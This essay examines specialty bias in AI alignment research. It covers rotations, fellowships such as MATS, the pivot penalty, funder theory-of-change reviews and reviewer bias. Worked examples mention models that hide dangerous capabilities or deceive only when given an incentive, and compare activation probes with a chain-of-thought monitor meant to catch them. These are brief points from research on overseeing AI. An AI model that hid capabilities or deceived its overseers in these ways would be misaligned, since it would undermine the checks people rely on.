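In many American bioscience programmes, doctoral students work in two to four laboratories during their first year and then join one for the rest of the degree. The computational biologist James Zou has each prospective student work with him on a mini project for two to three months, according to a profile of him, *The 2025 ISCB Overton Prize Award*. *Developing a graduate training program in Synthetic Biology* describes a British programme run by three institutions. Each student chooses two projects proposed by supervisors and writes a short report on each in the style of a journal article before settling on a direction for the next three years.

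Most descriptions of rotations emphasise the match between people. Zou wants to know whether he and the student have compatible research styles, tastes and interests. *Suggestions on leading an academic research laboratory group* advises heads of laboratories to ask their staff about a rotating student before recruiting her. Jabre, Bannon and colleagues (2021) tell students in *Ten simple rules for choosing a PhD supervisor* that this choice matters more than most others they make, and that a poor fit can be disastrous.

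A student's choice after rotating is therefore hard to interpret. If she tries a genetics laboratory and an imaging laboratory and joins the second, she may have concluded that imaging is the better way to study cells, or that the geneticist was never available. Only the first reason would be relevant to the law of the hammer. Her programme could find out which reason applied by asking which field she would recommend to a newcomer who was sure of a good supervisor in either.

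These accounts explain the purpose of rotations but don't measure how often they change a student's mind. A study at the United States Military Academy provides some evidence that exposure to a subject can. The academy randomly assigned students to take certain courses either during or after the semester in which they had to choose a major. The economists Richard Patterson, Nolan Pope and Aaron Feudo found that taking a course in that semester more than doubled the chance of choosing the matching major. About half of the effect lasted until graduation, even though students could easily switch majors.

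The result is encouraging for rotations because a few months with a subject can change what people choose, though choosing a major is a smaller commitment than choosing a research agenda. It is also worrying because the subject was no more important in one semester than in the next, so the students were partly responding to timing. A researcher who rotates through three subfields might likewise favour whichever came last.

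### What alignment fellowships offer

MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, is one of the main routes into alignment research. Its main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and fellows can apply for a funded extension of another 6 to 12 months. MATS organises its places into "streams", each built around a research agenda and led by one or more mentors. Applicants for winter 2027 could apply to several streams, but a matching process used their rankings and the mentors' to decide the offers. Seminars and workshops introduce fellows to other subjects, but the programme's description includes no planned rotation between subfields.

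The Anthropic Fellows Program has a similar structure. Anthropic matches fellows with mentors, and each fellow works on an empirical project aligned with the company's research priorities. More than 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced a paper, which would be hard for a fellow who moved to a new subfield every month.

The PIBBSS fellowship moves people into AI safety from other disciplines, rather than between subfields of AI safety. PrincInt, which runs it, pairs each researcher from a subject such as neuroscience or political theory with an AI safety mentor for three months, to work on a project that joins the researcher's own field to AI safety. An evolutionary biologist therefore arrives with a familiar method and looks for an alignment problem that suits it. This could make the field as a whole less dependent on a few methods, even if each fellow remains as attached to her own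 as before.

Some people arrange their own rotation by doing more than one fellowship. By one rough count, 139 of 647 alumni of nine fellowships (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, but the count does not show how many of them changed subfield in between.

Surveys of alumni don't show this either. In 2024, MATS reported on 72 alumni, 46% of the alumni from its first four programmes. Of these, 78% were working on alignment at an organisation or independently, but the survey did not compare their subfields before and after the programme. In a few comments, alumni mention a change of direction. One said they would probably have done some agent foundations work without the fellowship, and another that they would probably not have gone into technical research. An unsigned analysis of a later MATS survey covers 123 alumni. It gives no response rate and includes a warning that engaged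 and successful people were more likely to reply. It records the type of organisation they work for but not their research topics.

MATS already has applicants' rankings of the streams they want, and it could compare those rankings with what alumni published two years later. The most informative cases would be fellows who narrowly missed their first choice and joined a stream in another subfield. If most of them stayed in that subfield, the placement probably influenced them.

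### The pivot penalty

Anyone who does change subfield can expect to pay for it. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, studied millions of papers and patents and found that work had less impact the further its authors had moved from their earlier research. They measured the distance for papers by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with those the researcher's earlier papers cited:

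pivot = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here u and v list how often the old and new work cite each journal. The pivot is 0 if the two have the same mix of journals and 1 if they have none in common. Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cited a machine learning journal 30 times and a neuroscience journal 10 times, while her new paper cites the machine learning journal 10 times and a computer security journal 30 times. Her pivot is:

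1 − (30 × 10 + 10 × 0 + 0 × 30) ÷ (√1000 × √1000) = 0.7

Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots. The penalty for larger pivots appeared in nearly all fields and had grown over five decades.

The penalty could reflect selection, since researchers may move because their work is going badly, in which case their next papers might have done poorly anyway. Hill and colleagues addressed this partly by studying researchers affected by events they had not chosen. Some had built on other people's papers that journals later retracted, and others moved into Covid-19 research when the pandemic began. The penalty appeared in both groups. This makes selection a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out, since scientists still chose whether to work on Covid-19. In the retraction cases,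 losing the basis of one's research could also reduce its impact even without a move.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier working-paper version raised other concerns, including the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer, and the decision to measure distance by journals instead of fields. Timing matters because a researcher's first paper in a new area might do badly and her fifth very well. Measuring distance by journals is a particular problem for alignment because interpretability and evaluations researchers cite many of the same machine learning conferences. A researcher could move from one area to the other, replace most of her tools, and still appear to have made a small pivot.

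Established scientists who change fields also leave behind their reputations and contacts, which could account for much of the penalty. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) tested this with applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little of either to lose. Applicants who were changing discipline were still at a disadvantage. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional publication or citation records.

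The penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline. These applicants had probably already worked with that person, so the experience may have mattered as much as the letter. A rotation could provide both. In the later MATS survey, 21 alumni listed a reference from their mentor among the ways the fellowship had helped them.

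None of this counts strongly against short rotations, because the penalty applies to research published after a move, and a rotation need not produce any. The invented researcher from earlier would eventually produce 14 units a year in a new direction instead of 10, after two less productive years of learning. If she produced nothing during a two-month rotation, she would lose about 1.7 units. If she decided to move because of it, she would gain about 8 units over the rest of a five-year period. So the rotation is worthwhile if there is more than about a one-in-five chance that it will lead her to move and that moving is the right choice. With only two years left, moving would not be worthwhile, and neither would a rotation to help her decide.

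### Does a second method provide a second view of the problem?

The best argument for rotation is that a second skill could give a researcher a second way to describe a problem. An interpretability researcher who knows how to train probes may think of a deceptive model as one with a hidden signal in its activations. After building behavioural tests, she might also think of it as one whose deception shows only when there is an incentive for it. She can then consider which description suits a particular model, and may notice cases that neither covers.

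This requires enough skill to use the second method without help, and a few weeks may not provide it. Fellows in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme reported gaining an average of 1.53 points out of 10 in the depth of their technical skills and 1.93 in the breadth of their knowledge. A four-week placement would probably add less depth than a whole programme in one stream. The larger gain in breadth suggests that people can learn about other subfields without rotating through them. One of the alumni surveyed in 2024 said the greatest benefit had been a better picture of the field, gained from seminars, peers, other mentors and conversations at parties.

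The fellows rated themselves and there was no comparison group, but the ratings suggest a problem with short rotations. A month on another team may be more than enough time for a researcher to get to know its work, but too little for her to become competent at it. One placement of three months or more would be more likely than three one-month placements to give her a second way of describing a problem.

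Hosts can also pass on their biases. Another MATS alumnus valued "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers" above everything else in the programme. This is an efficient way to learn, but a fellow who does it with one mentor may adopt that person's definition of the problem along with the skills. Similarly, Pertti Saariluoma's chess players practised a new solution and then overlooked the alternative. A host who hopes to recruit the visitor also has little reason to dwell on the method's weaknesses. Rotating through two subfields should help somewhat, because the hosts will disagree and the visitor will have to decide between them. Each host could also ask her to finish by writing the strongest case against the host's agenda.

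Voluntary rotations may also attract the researchers who need them least. Someone who asks to spend three months with a rival subfield probably already doubts that her own methods suit every problem, while those who most need to go will say they are too busy. A laboratory could reach both groups by requiring a placement before anyone leads a team. Some would go grudgingly and learn little, but the laboratory would not be relying on people to notice their own bias.

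### Cheaper ways to work across subfields

Laboratories have other ways to expose researchers to a second method, some of which take much less time.

| Arrangement | Time needed | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | Several months, mostly on work the teams would do anyway | Each side sees the other's method applied to its own problem | Each side may do only the part it already knows |
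| Exchanged reviewers | A few hours per project | Real objections before the work begins | Nobody learns to use the other method |
| Secondment of a senior researcher | Three to six months | Time to become competent, for someone who influences budgets and hiring | The home team loses its leader for that time |

Exchanging reviewers is the easiest option to arrange. An evaluations team and an interpretability team could each comment on every new project the other starts. Reviewers from a rival subfield are likely to believe their own objections, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that this makes criticism more useful. Exchanging reviewers also avoids the pivot penalty, since nobody leaves their own subfield.

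Participants in joint projects would learn more if they exchanged tasks. If the interpretability researcher wrote the behavioural tests and the evaluations researcher trained the probes, both would work slowly and make beginners' mistakes. But each would have an expert to ask, and would learn which parts of the other's method are harder than they look.

A secondment costs the most, but it could affect the choices of many people besides the person who goes. The head of an interpretability team decides which projects to approve, whom to hire and what fellows learn first. If she returns from six months in an evaluations team with a different view of the problem, her whole team may change direction. She also has the most to lose by changing her mind, so a secondment might affect her beliefs less than a student's. Her employer could reduce that risk by guaranteeing her a post in either team afterwards.

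### A trial with placements in random order

A fellowship could test rotation with far fewer people than the several hundred that a study of established researchers might need. Suppose 60 fellows each spend four weeks in interpretability, four in evaluations and four in AI control. The organisers randomly assign ten fellows to each of the six possible orders. Everyone gets all three placements, so nobody has to spend a year on a waiting list.

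Before the programme, after each placement and a year after the end, the fellows would say which of the three subfields a talented newcomer should join and which project they would most like to do next. A year later, the organisers would check what the fellows were actually working on.

If the first placement had no influence, about 20 of the 60 fellows would afterwards recommend the subfield they had just worked in, because the lottery gives each a one-in-three chance of starting in her favourite. A count of 28 or more would occur by luck only about 2% of the time. If placements led half the fellows to recommend the subfield they had just worked in, the count would have about a 74% chance of reaching 28. The trial can be small because it is designed to detect a large, immediate change in opinion, whereas changes in what established researchers work on are rarer.

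Repeating the count after the third placement would show whether fellows favour their most recent host. If about 20 recommend the last subfield they visited, the order no longer matters much, and the three hosts may have balanced one another out. If 35 do, the rotation has mostly given an advantage to the last host. The fellows' answers a year later would show whether that advantage had faded, as about half of it did at the Military Academy.

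Randomising the order of rotations can't show whether rotating is better than staying in one subfield, because all 60 fellows rotate. To test that, the organisers could randomly assign another 30 fellows to spend all twelve weeks in one of the three subfields. If a much larger share of these fellows than of those who rotated recommended the subfield they had started in, it would suggest that rotation weakens the first host's influence. Thirty people would be enough to detect only a large difference. The organisers could also test whether fellows who rotated responded more to the strength of evidence than those who stayed.

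MATS could fit this into its present structure by using the main programme for rotations and the extension for a substantial project in the subfield each fellow chooses. Hosts would need small tasks for the four-week placements, such as reproducing a published result, which would also test whether visitors had learned to use the method. The main programme would produce fewer papers, and fellows who don't receive an extension might leave with nothing to show employers.

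Only fellows willing to work in all three subfields could take part, so the trial would provide little evidence about people who arrive already committed to one, and even less about senior researchers. A laboratory could randomly choose which of its willing team leaders goes on secondment first, but with three or four leaders per laboratory, learning anything from the results would require many laboratories and several years.

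## Do funders' theory-of-change reviews change research plans?

A funder can ask every applicant to defend their theory of change step by step, while a fellowship can rotate only people who are willing to move.

### Three steps and a rival

Suppose an interpretability team asks for money to build probes that catch models hiding dangerous capabilities. The project helps only if the probes work, a major laboratory adopts them, and they then catch a failure that nothing else would have caught. The team estimates the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying the estimates gives the chance that the whole plan pays off:

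0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.015

Reviewers can challenge each number. They might question the first by citing Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which describes activation monitoring as promising but not yet reliable enough for production systems. They might question the second by asking the team to name someone at a laboratory who would use the probes. If the team responds by making the probes need less compute, the chance of adoption might rise to 0.6 and the total to 0.018. This would improve the proposal without changing the team's plan to build probes.

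The reviewers could also ask what else might catch the same kind of failure. In a simpler project, a second model would read the first model's written reasoning and flag anything suspicious. This monitor is slightly less likely to catch something that nothing else would, but twice as likely to work:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.024

If the two projects cost the same, the monitor is 60% better than the original proposal and a third better than the improved one. Reviewers who examine only the applicant's own steps will miss this. They can correct the plan, but they don't examine the choice of method, which is what Kaplan warned about. The review corrects specialty bias only if someone has to describe the best alternative from another subfield.

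That person should not be the applicant. If the interpretability team overrates each of its own steps by just a fifth, its total becomes:

0.36 × 0.6 × 0.12 ≈ 0.026

The probes now rank above the monitor. Errors that look harmless at each step multiply, and this reverses the ranking. An evaluations or control researcher should therefore estimate the monitor's chances and comment on the estimates for the probes. A funder that can afford both projects should lower the last number for each, since the probes and the monitor would catch some of the same failures.

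### Do funders know whether plans change?

Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project all fund alignment research. None is known to have published a comparison between the plans applicants first submitted and the plans it funded. Such a comparison would be needed to show that thinking about the topics on a funder's application form changed applicants' plans, because the form itself can only show what the funder wants them to think about.

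A funder could make this comparison cheaply. Suppose 150 people submit short first proposals. The funder randomly assigns half of them to discuss the strongest rival approach from another subfield in their full proposal, and the other half only to explain their own steps. Someone who doesn't know which request each applicant received then records how many changed their method. If 20% of the first half and 5% of the second did so, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Self-selection would be less of a problem than in a trial of volunteers, because everyone who wants the grant has to answer.

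### Stanford's review

The closest evidence comes from Stanford University, where the AI institute withholds grant money until researchers complete an Ethics and Society Review. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year.

Applicants submit a statement of at least a page with their proposal, describing the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also give general principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them. The institute first chooses, on merit, the proposals it would like to fund. At least two members of a panel then read each one, one from the applicant's broad field and one with a different perspective. The panel's members came from departments including computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology.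 The panel can approve a project, ask the researchers to respond or, in rare cases, advise the institute not to fund it. The institute makes the final decision.

In the first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 smaller ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the smaller ones to respond, and eventually supported all 41. One large project aimed to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers. The researchers agreed to design their systems assuming a teacher would be in the room. Another team wanted to measure stress at work, and an oppressive employer could exploit those measurements. After meeting with one of the panel's chairs, the team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published.

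Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the 35 smaller projects, who said in 58% of the responses that the review had influenced the project's design. The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Of 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a concrete change they had made. Six said it was too early to point to a change but expected one, and five saw none. The remaining researcher said the panel's advice might have made a difference if the team had not already collected its data.

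Bernstein and colleagues report that one of the four had changed the project's guiding question, which is the kind of change a funder would hope for from a theory-of-change review. But the engineer they quote said only that the team "might flip our whole research approach" towards privacy.

These are all self-reports, and nobody compared the first plans with the final ones. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure researchers' attitudes before the review, and that a few people had applied for the grants because of the review. The survey got no response from a third of the projects. The researchers had also just received money from the institute, which may have made their answers more favorable, although outsiders conducted the interviews.

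The breakdown of the 58% raises another doubt. Among people whom the panel had asked for a response, 67% reported an influence, but that was only four of six. Judging from the published chart, so did about 55% of the others, most of whom had only written a statement and read some comments. They may have been polite, but writing the statement may also have accounted for much of the influence they reported. One engineer described a team that spent two hours inventing harmful uses for its own technology because it did not want to be embarrassed in front of the panel.

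The review also had a different purpose from a theory-of-change review. The panel asked what harm a project might do, and it raised questions about methods or merit on only two of the 35 smaller proposals. A team could satisfy the panel without considering whether another method would work better. Stanford's experience is therefore fair evidence that researchers will adjust a design to get funding, but weak evidence that they will give up a familiar method.

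One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped decide how much each ethical concern mattered. Multiplying probabilities gives false precision, but it at least gives reviewers and applicants a way to discuss how much each concern matters.

Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding by November 2024. It suggested that the process may have a lasting effect on how teams approach research. In one case, researchers building an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for more help. Stanford HAI's submission contains no new measure of how often plans change, but the review's staff already classify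 the risks and remedies in every proposal and in the panel's comments, so they have much of what they would need to produce one.

### What it costs to move a scientist

An applicant may agree that the rival project is better and still not want to do it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to overcome this reluctance among biomedical scientists. He studied calls for proposals on narrow topics, such as childhood brain tumours, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. He measured how similar each scientist's earlier work was to each call, then looked at who applied. If a scientist applies for an unfamiliar topic when the grant is large but not when it is small, her choices show roughly how much money she needs to change direction.

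Getting scientists to change research direction costs a great deal. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, an earlier summary of the research, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million before changing direction by 30%, a shift common in his data. The calls he studied typically set aside only $2 million to $3 million in total. According to an abstract of his 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered small, required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

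Familiarity with the topic influenced scientists' decisions to apply much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was most similar to a call for proposals had roughly 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile of similarity had.

Myers also checked whether the winners did the work the NIH had paid for. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, so the grants apparently did not change the scientists' priorities.

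Switching topics probably costs less in alignment. An interpretability researcher who takes up evaluations can keep much of her code and doesn't have to replace a laboratory full of animals and equipment. The $4 million is therefore a poor estimate of the cost in alignment, but it still suggests that many applicants who are offered an ordinary grant for the monitor instead of the probes after a review will improve their case for the probes or take it to another funder.

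### Changing a researcher or choosing a different one

A funder's published list of grants would look much the same whether a theory-of-change review led applicants to change their plans or led the funder to choose different applicants. For example, a funder might support eight interpretability projects and two evaluations projects one year, then five of each the next year, after introducing a review. Three interpretability applicants might have rewritten their plans, or the funder might have rejected three of them and funded three evaluations researchers instead, without anyone changing their mind.

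Myers's work suggests that much of funders' effect comes from choosing whom to fund. He found that the extra cost of directing research towards a topic might be more than offset because more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants. On that evidence, a funder that wants more evaluations research should first look for good evaluations researchers. If there aren't enough, it should then try to persuade interpretability researchers to switch.

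Choosing different people leaves the rejected applicants as prone to the law of the hammer as before, but it can still correct the effect on the field if they don't get equivalent funding elsewhere. If another funder pays for the three rejected interpretability projects, the field gains three evaluations projects and has as much interpretability research as before. A funder can learn which outcome occurred only by keeping the rejected applications and checking a year later what the applicants are working on.

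Alignment is a small field, so a funder may well run out of suitable people in the neglected subfield and have to pay researchers to move into it. Myers knew of no major funder that offered grants just for changing a laboratory's focus, since funders almost always expect papers in return. An alignment funder could pay an interpretability researcher who has accepted the case for evaluations to spend six months learning evaluation methods, then judge her by what she can do.

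### Reviewers have hammers too

Reviewers are specialists too, and they may prefer projects that resemble their own. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) cites a guide for grant applicants in which a reviewer who works on neurotoxicology describes thinking, during an NIH meeting, that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science."

Li measured this bias in almost 100,000 applications to the NIH. She counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists are cited more, so a simple comparison would have confused bias with quality. Permanent committee members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members, although the two groups are similarly qualified. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members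 but by different numbers of permanent members. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would.

The same reviewers were also better at recognising good work in their own area. Li could check this even for rejected applications, because many applicants had nearly finished the research and published it anyway. A simple model shows why a committee might accept the bias. Suppose a project deserves funding if its expected quality is above 70, and a reviewer adds 5 points to anything in her own field. She will wrongly recommend some projects between 65 and 70, but the committee will still do better by following her advice than by guessing. If her bias is large enough, the committee will learn too little from her recommendation for it to be worth following.

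Li estimated that the quality of NIH-funded research would have fallen by 2% to 3% if review committees had treated related applicants like unrelated ones, which suggests that the reviewers' expertise outweighed their bias. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

An alignment funder should be careful with this reassurance. Li judged quality by publications and citations, which in alignment may mostly reflect how many people work in a subfield. The NIH also organises its committees by theme, and each application's final score reflects its rank within its committee. A committee therefore can't win more money for its theme by praising every application, but it also never has to say whether a different theme deserves the money more, and the law of the hammer matters most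 in that comparison.

Funders could have specialists rank only the proposals in their own subfield, such as interpretability or evaluations, since that is what they judge best. A mixed group, including people with no stake in any of the subfields, would decide how much money each subfield receives.

*When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 research projects, saw other evaluators' scores and could then revise their own. Whether the other evaluators came from a similar field had no measurable effect. But evaluators lowered their scores after seeing critical ones more readily than they raised them after seeing favourable ones. This is a weakness in mixed groups, where one hostile reviewer from a rival subfield could lower a project's scores more than one enthusiast could raise them.

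Reviewers' bias can also affect research before anyone applies for funding. In Love's *When the experts are biased*, Li points out that a scientist who expects reviewers to dislike her field may put less effort into her research and her application. In alignment, a few funders pay for much of the work, so a student may choose a subfield by guessing what those funders like. Reviewing the applications they receive would not reveal the ones that students never wrote.

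### Telling funders what they want to hear

Once applicants start writing, they also guess what reviewers like. Interpretability is flexible enough that they can easily fit a justification to that guess. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* began as a critique of an article that listed many ways interpretability might help. An applicant with such a list can pick the theory of change that suits the funder without changing the research.

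Stanford's panel met a version of this problem when early applicants named possible harms and then argued that they were unlikely. The organisers then required applicants to say what they would do about each harm and to identify the part of the design that did it. It is harder to write a pleasing story about a specific commitment, and the commitment is easier to check later.

A theory-of-change review could use the same remedy. The funder could require a short letter from an engineer who would have to run the probes, rather than asking whether laboratories will adopt them. It could pay for a two-month test before releasing the rest of the money, rather than accepting an estimated 0.3 probability of technical success. When the grant ends, it could publish the applicants' estimates alongside the actual results. Applicants could still exaggerate, but a team with a record of inflated estimates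 would find it harder to persuade funders the next time.

### Discoveries that nobody could have justified in advance

Richard Ngo thinks that asking researchers about theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers them away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He had earlier defended interpretability against demands for practical uses, and he made this argument in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its change of course. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented the theory.

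In the worked example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the probe project leads to an unforeseen breakthrough in understanding neural networks, and that the breakthrough would be 90% likely to prevent a failure nothing else would catch. This adds 0.009 to the probes' original 0.015, which ties them with the monitor at 0.024. The decision then depends on a number that nobody can estimate and that most reviewers would leave out.

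But anyone can claim a 1% chance of a breakthrough, including the people building the monitor. Newton and Darwin are also examples chosen because they succeeded. Many curious people followed their interests just as freely and discovered nothing, and a funder has to choose whom to support before it knows who will succeed.

Ngo had also complained that much of the field had settled for marginal improvements and no longer aspired to solve alignment. Rohin Shah, who helped persuade the DeepMind team to change direction, replied that many people believe such improvements can substantially reduce the risk, and that the vast majority of the world's progress has come from them. Another commenter questioned whether curiosity deserved so much trust, since it had driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

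Ngo then narrowed his claim. He distinguished engineering approaches, which might make models safer without anyone being sure why, from scientific ones, which could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance that a method would work. He wanted more scientific work, and said agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were almost the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Ngo is developing a theory of how agents work, so the law of the hammer would predict this preference. The preference may still be right, and Shah's preference for the kind of work done at DeepMind is open to the same suspicion.

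The DeepMind team had conceded in the post that part of the field should ideally do curiosity-driven research, but it expected too many people to choose that work anyway, because researchers enjoy it most. If that is right, the dispute is largely about how much of the field should do such research, and a funder can choose its own proportion without deciding who is correct. It could, for example, reserve a fifth of its budget for researchers with a record of original discoveries and not ask them for a theory of change. It should fix the share before applications arrive, so that applicants who lose to a rival can't then claim the reserved money by calling their work basic science.
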